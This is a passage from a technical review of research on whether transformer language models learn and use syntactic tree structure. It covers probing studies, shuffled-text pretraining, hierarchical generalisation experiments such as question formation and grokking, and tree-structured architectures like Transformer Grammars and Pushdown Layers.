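The probe may also rely on meaning instead of grammar. Keys don't contain drawers, so a probe could often predict the links in "old keys in drawers" from what the words mean. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested probes of BERT, RoBERTa and an early GPT on sentences with clear grammar but invented words, like "the flimbs to the dorvet are on the plick". The structural probe and a second probe, which learns to predict the best tree directly, both did worse on these sentences with every model. One of the two lost 15.4 percentage points on average, but both still beat the baselines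 in most cases.

So meaning accounts for some of the probes' success, but probably not all of it. The drop may overstate the role of meaning, because "dorvet" was not in BERT's training data and is split into unfamiliar pieces, which could make its vectors worse in other ways. In their 2025 tests, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes did about as well on words a model rated unlikely in their context as on predictable ones. But an unlikely English word is still one the model was trained on, so this result only partly answers the criticism.

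The hardest objection to answer is that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. Seven years after the first structural probe, Vigneaux and colleagues still call it unproven that models use the structure these probes detect. The same objection applies to the attention results. Clark and colleagues cite work showing that attention weights can often change substantially without affecting a model's predictions. They also cite a study of translation models by Elena Voita and colleagues, who removed many heads with little loss in performance. The remaining heads tended to have recognisable functions, some of them syntactic, which hints that such heads are useful. Researchers have since intervened directly on grammatical information in larger models.

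### Training on shuffled sentences

BERT's success on many tasks may not depend on trees, because similar models can do well after pretraining on sentences without normal word order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha and colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words, then fine-tuned them on individual tasks with normal sentences. These models lost little performance on many tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of tests such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked-word training works mostly because it teaches a model which words tend to occur together, and most likely not because the model discovers syntax.

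A year later, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) responded in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They probed models trained on shuffled text and found that the models had retained information about the original word order. This was partly because earlier researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. A model could learn from these pieces what it means for two positions to be adjacent.

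Some information survived even when the shuffling came after the splitting. Position 40 exists only in long sentences, which use somewhat different words from short ones. A word's frequency at a given position therefore still carries a little information about sentence length.

Removing the position embeddings did far more damage than shuffling the text. The earlier studies had reported that these embeddings were crucial even for models trained on shuffled text, and *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found the same contrast in a test of word analogies. Different ways of shuffling the training text changed the results only slightly, while a model without position embeddings did substantially worse. If shuffled positions carry almost no information, the difference probably comes from fine-tuning. A model pretrained on shuffled text still has a vector for every position and can learn to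 use these vectors when fine-tuned on normal sentences, whereas a model without position embeddings gets no information about word order at either stage.

The choice of tasks matters too. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that scrambling the input lowered performance on nearly all the GLUE tasks. But when a language model first guessed the original order from the scrambled words, performance fell little or not at all. Few sensible sentences can be made from "keys", "drawers", "old", "in" and "rust", for example. Ravishankar and colleagues showed that a variety of other tasks do require word order, often to an extent that fine-tuning can't make up for.

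High GLUE scores after shuffled training are therefore weak evidence about trees, because those tasks can mostly be solved without them. A more direct test is to look for the tree in a model trained on shuffled text. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their whole analysis on one of Sinha's models and report that none of their results carried over. The probe did worse on some of the relations it had recovered best from normal models. The researchers suggest that models learn these relations by recognising short, fixed sequences of words, which would also explain why the probe finds them much more easily than links between distant clauses.

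## Small transformers that choose between a linear and a hierarchical rule

BERT's training text included many sentences that only a tree-based rule handles correctly, so its results don't show what a transformer would learn without them. To find out, researchers train small networks on sentences that fit two rules equally well, one based on word order and one based on the tree. They then test the networks on sentences where the rules give different answers. A network generalises hierarchically if it follows the tree rule on these sentences.

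### One question, two rules

English forms a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary moves (the linear rule) or that the main clause's auxiliary moves (the hierarchical rule). Both rules pick "does" here, so the example doesn't show which rule is correct.

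"My walrus who doesn't sing does move" separates them:

- Linear rule: "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"
- Hierarchical rule: "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one, yet still learn the hierarchical rule, so they must be born with a bias towards it. Linguists dispute both how rare such questions are and whether the bias has to be inborn. Researchers can exclude these questions entirely from a network's training data.

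Most later studies use the tasks in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). Half of the 100,000 training examples turn a statement into a question, and the other half only repeat the statement. In training, the network repeats statements like "my walrus who doesn't sing does move" but never has to turn one into a question. The score is the percentage of questions that the network starts with the right word, counting only sentences where the two rules give different first words. The hierarchical rule scores 100 percent, the linear rule 0, and a random choice among the four auxiliaries 25.

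In the second task, the model changes a sentence from past to present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject, "zebra", and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". "The keys to the cabinet" poses the same agreement problem. In the training examples, both rules always give the same verb.

The tests rule out the simplest linear rule, but a network could still get a perfect score by using another rule about word order instead of a tree. In the tense task, the subject is always the first noun, so the network could make the verb agree with the first noun. In the question task, it could move the first auxiliary unless "who" or "that" comes before it, in which case it would move the second.

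The tasks are still in use. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies them to networks with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives similar tasks to large language models.

### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

McCoy and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks, none of them transformers. In each, an encoder processed the sentence and a decoder produced the result. The table gives median scores over 100 random starting points for some of the designs. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

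| Network | Questions | Tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 2% | 4% |
| GRU | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention by location | 78% | 0% |
| GRU with the tree marked by brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU with correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured GRU with wrong trees | 5% | 7% |

A few recurrent designs preferred the hierarchical rule for questions, but none did for tense. Only the network whose computation followed the correct tree did well on both tasks. Its structure didn't guarantee this result, because the same design learned the linear rule perfectly from question data that required it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require built-in syntactic structure.

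### Transformers that switched late

At first, transformers seemed to confirm this. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained encoder–decoder transformers with three layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Training lasted up to 100 passes through the data, ending early if performance on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving. The transformers' median score on the question task was 0.03 percent, lower than that of any recurrent network in the comparison.

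The transformers also followed linear rules in tense and negation. When asked to negate "because the cat will swim the bird will sing", they tended to put "not" in the first clause instead of the main one. Petty and Frank inferred that larger transformers handle syntax well mainly because of their huge training sets, not because of a helpful bias in their design.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They trained GPT-style transformers with two to ten layers, four heads per layer and 512-dimensional vectors for 300,000 steps, using ten random starts for each depth. On the question task, the training loss was flat after about 10,000 steps, but the score on deciding sentences kept rising long after that. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. At the best depth, the average score rose from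 under 40 percent, when early stopping would have ended training, to just under 90 percent. On the tense task, it rose from under 50 percent to just under 80 percent.

Success also depended on depth, with most runs succeeding at intermediate depths and few or none at the shallowest and deepest. Later studies used six layers for the question task and four for the tense task.

Murty and colleagues also measured how tree-like the models' computations were. If a network builds its vectors along a tree, the vector for a phrase such as "my walrus" should depend little on the words outside the phrase. They compared each phrase's vector in the full sentence with its vector when the model read the phrase alone. They then searched for the tree whose phrase vectors changed least, and scored each model by how much less these vectors changed than those of random trees. The models with the best depth scored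 highest. But even in models that failed on the deciding sentences, the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct ones, so a transformer can organise its vectors roughly along the tree and still move the wrong auxiliary.

### Predicting the whole sentence

Murty and colleagues blamed early stopping, and partly depth, for the earlier failures. But the training objectives also differed. Petty and Frank's models predicted only the output sentence, while Murty and colleagues' own GPT-style models also predicted every word of the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives, including these two, with five random starts each. It trained the models for these two objectives for the same 300,000 steps.

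Only transformers trained with the GPT objective, predicting each next word, did well on all the tasks, which included English questions, German questions and passives. They averaged about 75 percent on English questions, and some runs reached 100 percent. No encoder-decoder run trained to predict only the output reached 100 percent, so stopping training early can't fully explain Petty and Frank's result.

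The closest comparison used a GPT-style network with the same causal mask, but its training loss counted only errors on the output. Its best average on English questions was 60 percent, with 12 layers. A GRU trained to predict every word also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, so the effect of the training objective isn't specific to attention.

A likely reason is that a model must learn agreement to predict its input. After "my walrus who the dogs do like", the next auxiliary should be "does", because it agrees with "walrus" and not with the nearer "dogs". A model that sees the complete sentence before writing anything can copy the auxiliary instead. The repeated statements give the model practice at predicting agreement, and when Ahuja and colleagues removed them, the GPT-style models did much worse on questions.

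In the tense task, the encoder–decoder models scored almost as well as the GPT-style ones, but they probably used the first-noun shortcut. Their tree score stayed low throughout training, and a linear probe identified a word's grammatical category only 50 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent in the GPT-style model. On a related agreement task, Ahuja and colleagues checked every verb in the sentence, not just the main one. A model that always made verbs agree with the first noun would score 33 percent, and the GPT-style models did substantially better.

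### Both rules in the same network

Ahuja and colleagues found that a model keeps both rules, although the late switch suggests that it replaces the linear rule with the hierarchical one. They switched off some of the 48 attention heads in a trained model without changing its weights. After 15,000 steps, the full model scored 30 percent on the deciding questions. One selection of heads scored 100 percent. Another scored 0 but got all the ambiguous questions right, so it followed the linear rule.

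The linear selection first appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5 percent. Both could be found for most of the remaining training. The delay is therefore mostly the time the hierarchical rule takes to dominate the output after the model has learned it.

Ahuja and colleagues chose the heads using 100 deciding sentences, so the selection itself might have created the rules. However, the same procedure found neither rule in untrained networks. It also failed to find the linear rule when the training data included 10,000 deciding questions, even after the researchers tried 128 settings. But models with one head per layer averaged about 70 percent on the deciding questions without containing either group of heads, so competition between two groups can't be the whole explanation.

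*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on the question task. Removing attention heads hardly affected accuracy on sentences like those in training. On sentences where the linear and hierarchical rules give different answers, it raised or lowered accuracy, depending on the type of head.

### The sentences that decide the outcome

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed the repeated statements while keeping the model and objective fixed, using 50 random starts. Some statements are centre-embedded, like "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", and others are right-branching, with the clause at the end, like "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait".

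When all the repeated statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Making 1 percent of them right-branching lowered the scores considerably. With 99 percent right-branching statements, the models consistently followed the linear rule. Without any centre-embedded statements, they scored about 25 percent, the same as guessing, so they had learned neither rule for such sentences.

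Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a model must track to predict the next word in each kind of sentence. In their right-branching statements, each auxiliary directly follows its subject, so the model only needs to relate neighbouring words. In centre-embedded statements, the distance between subject and auxiliary varies and the model has to keep track of two subjects, which it can do more efficiently with a tree.

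The tense task gave a similar result, although its centre-embedded training sentences were ambiguous between the two rules. With 5 percent centre-embedded sentences, most runs did worse than chance on test sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are here". As the share rose to 50 percent, most runs learned to get these right. Training on relative clauses therefore improved performance on sentences with prepositional phrases.

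The results also depended on the random seed. Every run reached perfect accuracy on ambiguous sentences, where both rules give the same answer. On sentences where the rules give different answers, many runs kept switching between the rules throughout training. The runs that settled down ended close to either 0 or 100 percent on these sentences, so an average such as 75 percent may not describe any individual run.

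Greater variety in tree shapes encouraged the models to learn a general rule, and the mix of sentence types determined which one. With fewer than five different shapes among the centre-embedded statements, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to shapes they had seen or very similar ones. With 5 to 20 shapes, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. When 99 percent of the statements were right-branching, more variety in the other 1 percent made the models settle on the linear rule instead.

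Qin and colleagues attribute the late switch to competition between the two kinds of statement. They report that when one kind dominates completely, the models learn its rule without the long delay.

### Is the tree rule simpler?

"Move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler than a rule about main clauses. But a model that predicts every word has to account for whole sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that the simplest description of those is often a tree grammar. They compare grammars with Bayes' rule:

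P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules.

They wrote two grammars for the agreement task. In the tree grammar, each verb agrees with its subject, and in the linear grammar, with the most recent noun. The linear grammar produces a sentence strictly from left to right, so it can't reuse one set of noun-phrase rules for subjects and objects. To cover 180 sentence patterns, it needed 41 non-terminals and 63 rules, while the tree grammar needed 25 non-terminals and 38 rules. The two grammars shared 120 patterns, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb", and these became the training data.

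The table gives log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better. It includes a list that memorises every pattern and a grammar that allows any category to follow any other. The last column is for a smaller dataset with 12 patterns.

| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
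| Memorised list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The tree grammar scores best for 120 patterns, but the grammar without any structure scores best for 12, because there is too little variety to justify the extra rules. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each dataset behaved accordingly: they chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly 100 percent of the time after training on 120 patterns, but showed no preference after training on 12, choosing it about 50 percent of the time.

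How much better the tree grammar scores depends on how well the researchers wrote the grammar they compared it with. When an algorithm merged redundant symbols in both grammars, the gap for 120 patterns shrank from 229 to 67, though the tree grammar still scored better. The evidence also comes from only two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation.

The argument also doesn't account for everything that affects the outcome. Its probabilities depend only on the data, but when trained on the 12 patterns, a two-layer transformer followed the linear rule while deeper ones showed no preference. Qin and colleagues object that simplicity doesn't explain why models learn the hierarchical rule late, or why identical models with different random starts end up with different rules. Simplicity may explain which rule suits the data best, but how training leads to a rule needs a separate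 explanation.

### A sudden change in BERT's attention

Grammar can also appear abruptly when a model trains on real text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT models from scratch and repeatedly checked whether their attention heads followed grammatical links, as Clark and colleagues had done with a fully trained BERT. During a brief period early in training, the loss dropped steeply and the heads' accuracy on these links rose sharply. Soon afterwards, the models began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

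To test whether the attention caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs:

| Attention to linked words | Training-task loss | BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
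| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The drop in BLiMP is evidence that this attention helps grammatical ability develop, but Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it is necessary is too strong, since the penalised models still scored well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The penalty also made BERT worse at predicting words in general. Linked words are often the most informative ones in a sentence, so some of the damage may have little to do with trees. Rewarding the attention didn't improve grammar, and across ordinary runs with different random starts, models with more of this attention weren't better at grammar.

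The penalty's effect depended heavily on when the researchers removed it. Removing it after 3,000 steps led to slightly better predictions than normal training, though this advantage faded with longer training. With the penalty in place, the models learned another way to reduce the loss after about 6,000 steps. If the penalty continued well past that point, the sudden rise in grammatical attention did not occur even after the penalty was removed. As in the question task, two solutions seem to compete, and early training affects which one prevails.

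### Positional encoding, the missing comparison

None of these transformer studies compared positional encodings. They varied the depth, the objective or the data, and Chen and colleagues kept BERT's standard architecture. We therefore don't know whether relative or rotary encoding would make a model more likely to learn the hierarchical rule. The choice could matter, because it strongly affected the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on invented grammars.

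The nearest evidence is from recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues compared attention based only on the location of words with attention that also used their content. On the question task, adding content raised the score of the simplest recurrent network from 43 to 64 percent but lowered the GRU's from 78 to 17 percent.

A second experiment tested the role of counting. Part of an LSTM's internal state can grow without limit, which helps it count words and so track their positions, while a GRU's state stays within a fixed range. Limiting the LSTM's state in the same way raised its score from 5 to 43 percent, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 percent. These results fit the idea that a network that can easily track linear position is more likely to adopt a linear rule, but the changes also affected how the networks stored information in general.

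## Transformers that are given the tree

If a plain transformer already forms adequate trees, giving it the correct ones should add little. Researchers have tested this by building the tree into a transformer's positional encoding or attention and comparing it with an ordinary transformer of about the same size. A large gain suggests that ordinary training misses part of the tree. But the extra component can also help for reasons unrelated to grammar, so it is useful to run a control in which the model gets wrong trees.

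### A code for each place in a tree

Programs are the easiest case, because the grammar of the programming language determines the tree. Shiv and Quirk (2019), in *Novel positional encodings to enable tree-based transformers*, replaced a token's position in the row with its path from the root of the tree. Each step of the path takes up one pair of numbers, (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, with the most recent step first. For the three-level tree [[the keys] [are here]], the codes are:

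| Node | Path from the root | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| whole sentence | none | 0 0 0 0 |
| the keys | left | 1 0 0 0 |
| are here | right | 0 1 0 0 |
| the | left, left | 1 0 1 0 |
| keys | left, right | 0 1 1 0 |
| are | right, left | 1 0 0 1 |
| here | right, right | 0 1 0 1 |

Moving to a parent deletes the first pair, shifts the rest forward and puts zeros at the end. This turns the code for "keys", 0110, into 1000, the code for "the keys". Moving to a child shifts everything back by one pair and writes the new step at the front. The path from "keys" to "are" is up, up, right, left, which gives the codes 1000, 0000, 0100 and 1001.

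Each of these moves is the same operation at every node. Moving up multiplies the code by a matrix, and moving down also multiplies it by a matrix but then adds a constant vector. An attention head can therefore learn a relation such as "the parent's other child" once and apply it throughout the tree, much as sine and cosine encodings let it learn "one token back" in a sequence.

The code's length limits the depth it can represent. Four numbers hold two steps, so a third step down the tree pushes the first step off the end. Shiv and Quirk therefore made their codes long enough for 32 steps. Because each code describes one position rather than the whole tree, its length grows linearly with depth, whereas Smolensky's tensors grow exponentially.

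Shiv and Quirk's largest gain, 22 percentage points on translating JavaScript into CoffeeScript, was over a tree-structured LSTM. They compared the encoding with an ordinary transformer on other tasks. In translating between two invented programming languages, both designs were nearly perfect on short programs, and the tree version made clearly fewer errors on long ones. In the other comparison, the models turned English questions into database queries, with tree positions only for the output:

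| Questions about | Test questions | Tree positions | Ordinary transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | 140 | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| Geography | 200 | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| Flights | 450 | 86.4% | 84.4% |

The difference on flights amounts to nine questions, and on jobs to one.

### One principle for rows and trees

Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows by a fixed amount with each token. *Algebraic Positional Encodings* (Kogkalidis, Bernardy and Garg, 2023) derives both this encoding and one for trees from the principle that combining two steps in the structure should correspond to multiplying two matrices.

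A sequence has only one kind of step, to the next token, so it needs only one matrix, W. This matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Each step forward multiplies the vector by W, and each step back multiplies it by the inverse of W. In suitable axes, W is a set of rotations in separate planes, apart from possible reflections. The learned query and key matrices can include the change to these axes, so for sequences this is practically rotary encoding with trainable angles.

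A binary tree needs two matrices, L for a step down to the left and R for a step down to the right. Their inverses represent the steps back up. The score of "are" for "keys" in the tree above is then

qᵀ R⁻¹ L⁻¹ R L k

where q is the query of "keys" and k is the key of "are". If two nodes share the first part of their paths from the root, that part cancels. For "the" and "keys", only L⁻¹R remains, as it does for any left child and its right sibling. The score therefore depends on the route between two nodes and not on where in the tree they are.

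The order of multiplication has to matter. If LR equalled RL, the four matrices between "keys" and "are" would cancel, and the encoding would treat the two words as if they were in the same place. Rotations in the same set of planes give the same product in either order, so adding a second set of angles to rotary encoding would not be enough to represent trees.

Kogkalidis and colleagues trained models to copy trees and to rearrange them by repeatedly rotating their branches. The models wrote out the copied trees branch by branch and the rotated ones level by level. The table gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so 1 is perfect.

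| Positional encoding | Copying | Rotating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sines and cosines | 5.68 | 6.93 |
| Rotary, trained angles | 1.70 | 4.07 |
| Algebraic, for rows | 1.63 | 2.95 |
| Shiv and Quirk's tree codes | 1.07 | 2.60 |
| Algebraic, for trees | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Some of the row encodings slightly outperformed the algebraic tree encoding when the models copied trees level by level, because that task hardly requires the tree. All of these tasks are artificial and include the tree as part of the problem, whereas a model that processes sentences has to get the tree from another source.

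### Learning which neighbours belong together

*Tree Transformer* (Wang, Lee and Chen, 2019) learns to fill in masked words, as BERT does, and infers the tree from raw text in the process. In every layer, an extra component estimates how strongly each pair of neighbouring words belongs together, and weak links reduce attention between phrases.

For each word, the model divides a probability of 1 between the left and right neighbours. The link between two neighbouring words is the square root of the product of their probabilities for each other. In "the old keys in drawers rust", suppose "old" and "keys" each have a probability of 0.9 for the other, so their link is 0.9. "Keys" then has 0.1 left for "in", and if "in" has 0.4 for "keys", their link is √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2. The model multiplies the attention between "old" and "in" by the product of the links between them, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

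Later layers can only strengthen a link:

new link = old link + (1 − old link) × this layer's estimate

An estimate of 0.5 in the second layer raises the link between "keys" and "in" from 0.2 to 0.6. Phrases therefore merge into larger ones from layer to layer, until the top layers attend freely to the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues extract a tree by splitting the sentence at its weakest links, starting from the top layers.

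The model's training data was about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. A ten-layer version with 51 million weights had a perplexity of 45.7 on masked words, compared with 48.1 for an ordinary 12-layer transformer with 52 million, but ran about 1.2 times slower. Its trees had a median F1 score of 49.5 against human annotation. Always branching to the right scores 39.8 and random trees score 21.6, so the model had learned something about English phrases. It found 68 percent of noun phrases but only 39 percent of verb phrases.

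### A negative result

Ginn's *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (November 2024) reported that these trees represent syntactic constituency poorly in a larger model. Ginn added the same kind of component to the standard BERT design and trained the resulting model, which has 124 million weights, on 51 million tokens.

The links were close to 0.5 in the first layer, 0.75 in the second and 0.875 in the third, regardless of the words. The formula produces these values if every word divides its probability equally between its neighbours. From the fourth layer on, the model was practically an ordinary transformer.

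The small remaining differences showed preferences, but not for English phrases. In sentences like "the dogs run", the model correctly joined "the" to the noun first 93 percent of the time. But with an adjective, as in "the big dog", it joined "the" to "big" first 82 percent of the time. Ginn suggests that the model may simply tend to join the first two words of a sentence. It kept a relative clause as one phrase in only about 5 percent of cases, and it often split long words such as "rutabaga" across different phrases.

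Ginn also trained models to detect agreement errors. For the two harder tests, as in the tense task, the training sentences fitted both the linear and the tree rule, and the test sentences required the tree rule. These are average F1 scores over ten runs, where guessing would give about 50:

| Model | Sentences like those in training | Tree rule required | Tree rule required, very deep nesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
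| BERT, no pretraining | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree Transformer, no pretraining | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pretrained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree Transformer, pretrained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

The pretrained Tree Transformer beat the pretrained BERT by 2.8 points on the deepest sentences, although BERT was pretrained on far more text. But all the differences are small, and Ginn points out that imposing almost any structure on a model, even a random one, can help a little.

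The formula Ginn prints for a link differs from the original because it multiplies the probabilities that one word gives to its own two neighbours. These add up to 1, so the result can never exceed 0.5. This may be only a misprint, but if the program used the same formula, the first layer couldn't form a strong link, and the flat values would be poor evidence against the original design.

Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of the same problem when they started from the weights of a trained BERT. The model predicted words better than one trained from scratch, but its trees were much worse. They concluded that a well-trained transformer doesn't need to find reasonable trees, because its loss falls anyway. A model that learns trees only to help it predict words may stop learning them once it can predict well without them.

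### Generating the tree with the words

A more reliable source is a parser trained on hand-annotated trees. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, used text with parsed trees to train a model that generates each sentence together with its tree:

`(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S)`

An ordinary transformer can train on text in this form too. *Trees in transformers* (2021) constructs a single layer that recovers a tree's structure from its written-out form, for inputs up to a fixed length. Transformer Grammars also restrict attention. When a phrase closes, the model attends only to the parts of that phrase and combines them into one vector. Later tokens can attend to this vector but not to the words in the phrase.

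After "the keys to the cabinet", the model closes the noun phrase and opens a verb phrase. To predict "are", it can attend to the symbols for the open sentence and verb phrase and to the summary of the noun phrase, but not to "cabinet". The model therefore has to learn during training to encode in the summary that the phrase is plural.

Sartran and colleagues compared three designs, all with 252 million weights, after training on about 40 million words of news. The syntax score comes from 31 sets of test sentences that compare how unexpected a model finds different continuations. For example, "painted" should be more surprising at the end of "the painting that the artist deteriorated painted" than "deteriorated" is at the end of "the painting that the artist painted deteriorated". The results are averages over 100 random starts:

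| Model | Syntax score | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words only | 69.5% | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Words and brackets, ordinary attention | 80.2% | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5% | 30.3 | 26.3 |

Giving the model the tree raised its syntax score by 13 points, and nearly 11 of those came from adding brackets to the text. Restricting attention added only about two points and made predictions for whole documents much worse. The restriction reduces each earlier sentence to a single vector, and Sartran and colleagues found that the model was especially bad at predicting words that had appeared in earlier sentences. The model also had more trouble with rare words.

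In a control with wrong trees, which always branched left, always branched right or had their branches reversed, the Transformer Grammar scored between 52 and 57 percent. This was well below the model without trees, so the gain depends on having the right structure.

The positional encoding, by contrast, hardly mattered. Transformer Grammars normally encode the difference in tree depth between two tokens. Replacing this with their distance in the sequence, or removing the positional encoding, changed the syntax score by at most 0.3 points. The mask leaves a head so few tokens to attend to that position is of little use for choosing among them.

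*Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) describes models that generate dependency trees instead of phrase trees, and reports that they do better than the phrase-based models at predicting text and on syntactic tests.

### Tracking depth without brackets

Brackets make the text longer, and a mask blocks information that might still be useful. *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by storing a number for each word that records its depth in the phrases completed so far. The model learns a vector for each depth and adds it to the word's key, so depth influences attention but doesn't fully determine it.

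After "the dog is", the depths are 1, 1, 0, because "the dog" is a complete phrase and "is" has not yet joined anything. When the model predicts "happy", an extra attention head selects which earlier phrase the new word should complete. If it selects "the dog", the model first joins "is" and "happy", then joins the result to "the dog", and the depths become 2, 2, 2, 2. A parser supplies the correct selections during training, but afterwards the model makes its own and needs no parser.

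For "the keys to the cabinet", bracketed as in the first section, the depths are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. "Keys" has depth 2 and "cabinet" has depth 4, so a head that attends more to nouns at low depths finds the subject however long the phrase is. On test sentences with an agreement attractor, the model with depths attended less to the attractor. It chose the right verb nearly 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 60 percent for an ordinary transformer.

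Both models had 16 layers and trained on the same news text that Sartran and colleagues used. With depths, the overall syntax score rose from 69.5 to 82.3 percent, about the same as for Transformer Grammars, and accuracy on BLiMP rose from 70.1 to 75.6 percent. Perplexity did not get worse (19.9 against 20.1). After training on bracket strings up to ten levels deep, the model with depths picked the correct closing bracket 68 percent of the time in strings 15 to 50 levels deep, compared with 41 percent for the ordinary model.

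The main computational burden is memory. A word's depth changes as the sentence grows, so its key depends on which later token is attending to it. The model therefore has to store a key for each pair of tokens rather than one for each token.

### Less text, but a parser

Murty and colleagues also trained both designs on different amounts of parsed Wikipedia text. The model with depths did as well on the syntax tests after training on 10 million tokens as an ordinary model did after training on more than 40 million. Overall, they estimate that the model with depths needs between a third and a fifth as much text.

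That figure doesn't count the data used to train the parser, which learned from hand-annotated trees and was a pretrained network with self-attention. Some of the grammar that the new model learned so quickly therefore came from another transformer that had already been trained on a lot of text. Many languages also lack a good parser, and Murty and colleagues tested only English. Evaluation also takes a lot of compute, because a sentence's probability is a sum over all its possible trees. Both groups approximated this sum with up to 300 candidate trees per sentence.

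Training on more text can replace most of what the parser provides. The smallest GPT-2, which has fewer weights than the Transformer Grammar but trained on over nine billion tokens, scored 78.4 percent on the same syntax tests without any trees. Gopher, a plain transformer with 280 billion weights, scored 79.5 percent, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, scored 79.7. The Transformer Grammar's 13-point advantage over a plain model trained on the same text shrinks to about four points against GPT-2 and three against the much larger models. However, the Transformer Grammar had help on this test from a separate parser that proposed the candidate trees.

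Adding trees helps less when the model has already learned from a lot of text. When Murty and colleagues inserted their layers into a medium-sized GPT-2 and trained it further, its scores rose by less than one point on three of four language-understanding tasks and fell slightly on the fourth. Such tasks are a weak test of grammar, as they were for the models trained on shuffled text.

These experiments used models far smaller than current ones, and leading developers don't appear to have adopted the designs. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, for example, still take a flat sequence of tokens as input. The reason may be the computation needed to parse trillions of tokens as much as any lack of benefit. In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues reported weak results for links between clauses, which suggests there may be room for improvement, but a direct test would require training a large model with and without trees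 on the same text.

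## Whether large language models use tree structure

Nearly all large language models read plain text without brackets, so if they use trees, they must have learned to build them. Researchers can test whether a model uses trees by giving it tasks whose answers depend on the tree. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also intervene on its internal vectors.

### Deleting words from a sentence

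Suppose a person or model is told that John says "she had" instead of "she had an idea", and is asked what he would say instead of "we put some orders together". The answer is "we put together" if John's rule is to drop the noun phrase after the verb, and "we put some" if it is to drop the last two words. Both rules fit the one example, so the answer shows what kind of rule the person or model tends to infer.

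Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, gave puzzles like this to people and language models in English and Chinese. The instructions didn't mention phrases or even deletion. The words left over usually don't form a grammatical sentence, so a model can't solve the puzzle just by writing likely text. The published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2025), covers 372 people. Most of the tests used a ChatGPT model from March 2023, but GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results.

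Both people and models tended to delete whole constituents. On simple sentences with the same structure in both languages, people deleted a whole constituent 93 percent of the time in English and 97 percent in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87 percent of the time in English but only 43 percent in Chinese. All four rates were above chance. For comparison, "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" contains 35 strings of two or more neighbouring words, not counting the whole sentence, and only seven are constituents in the tree from the first section.

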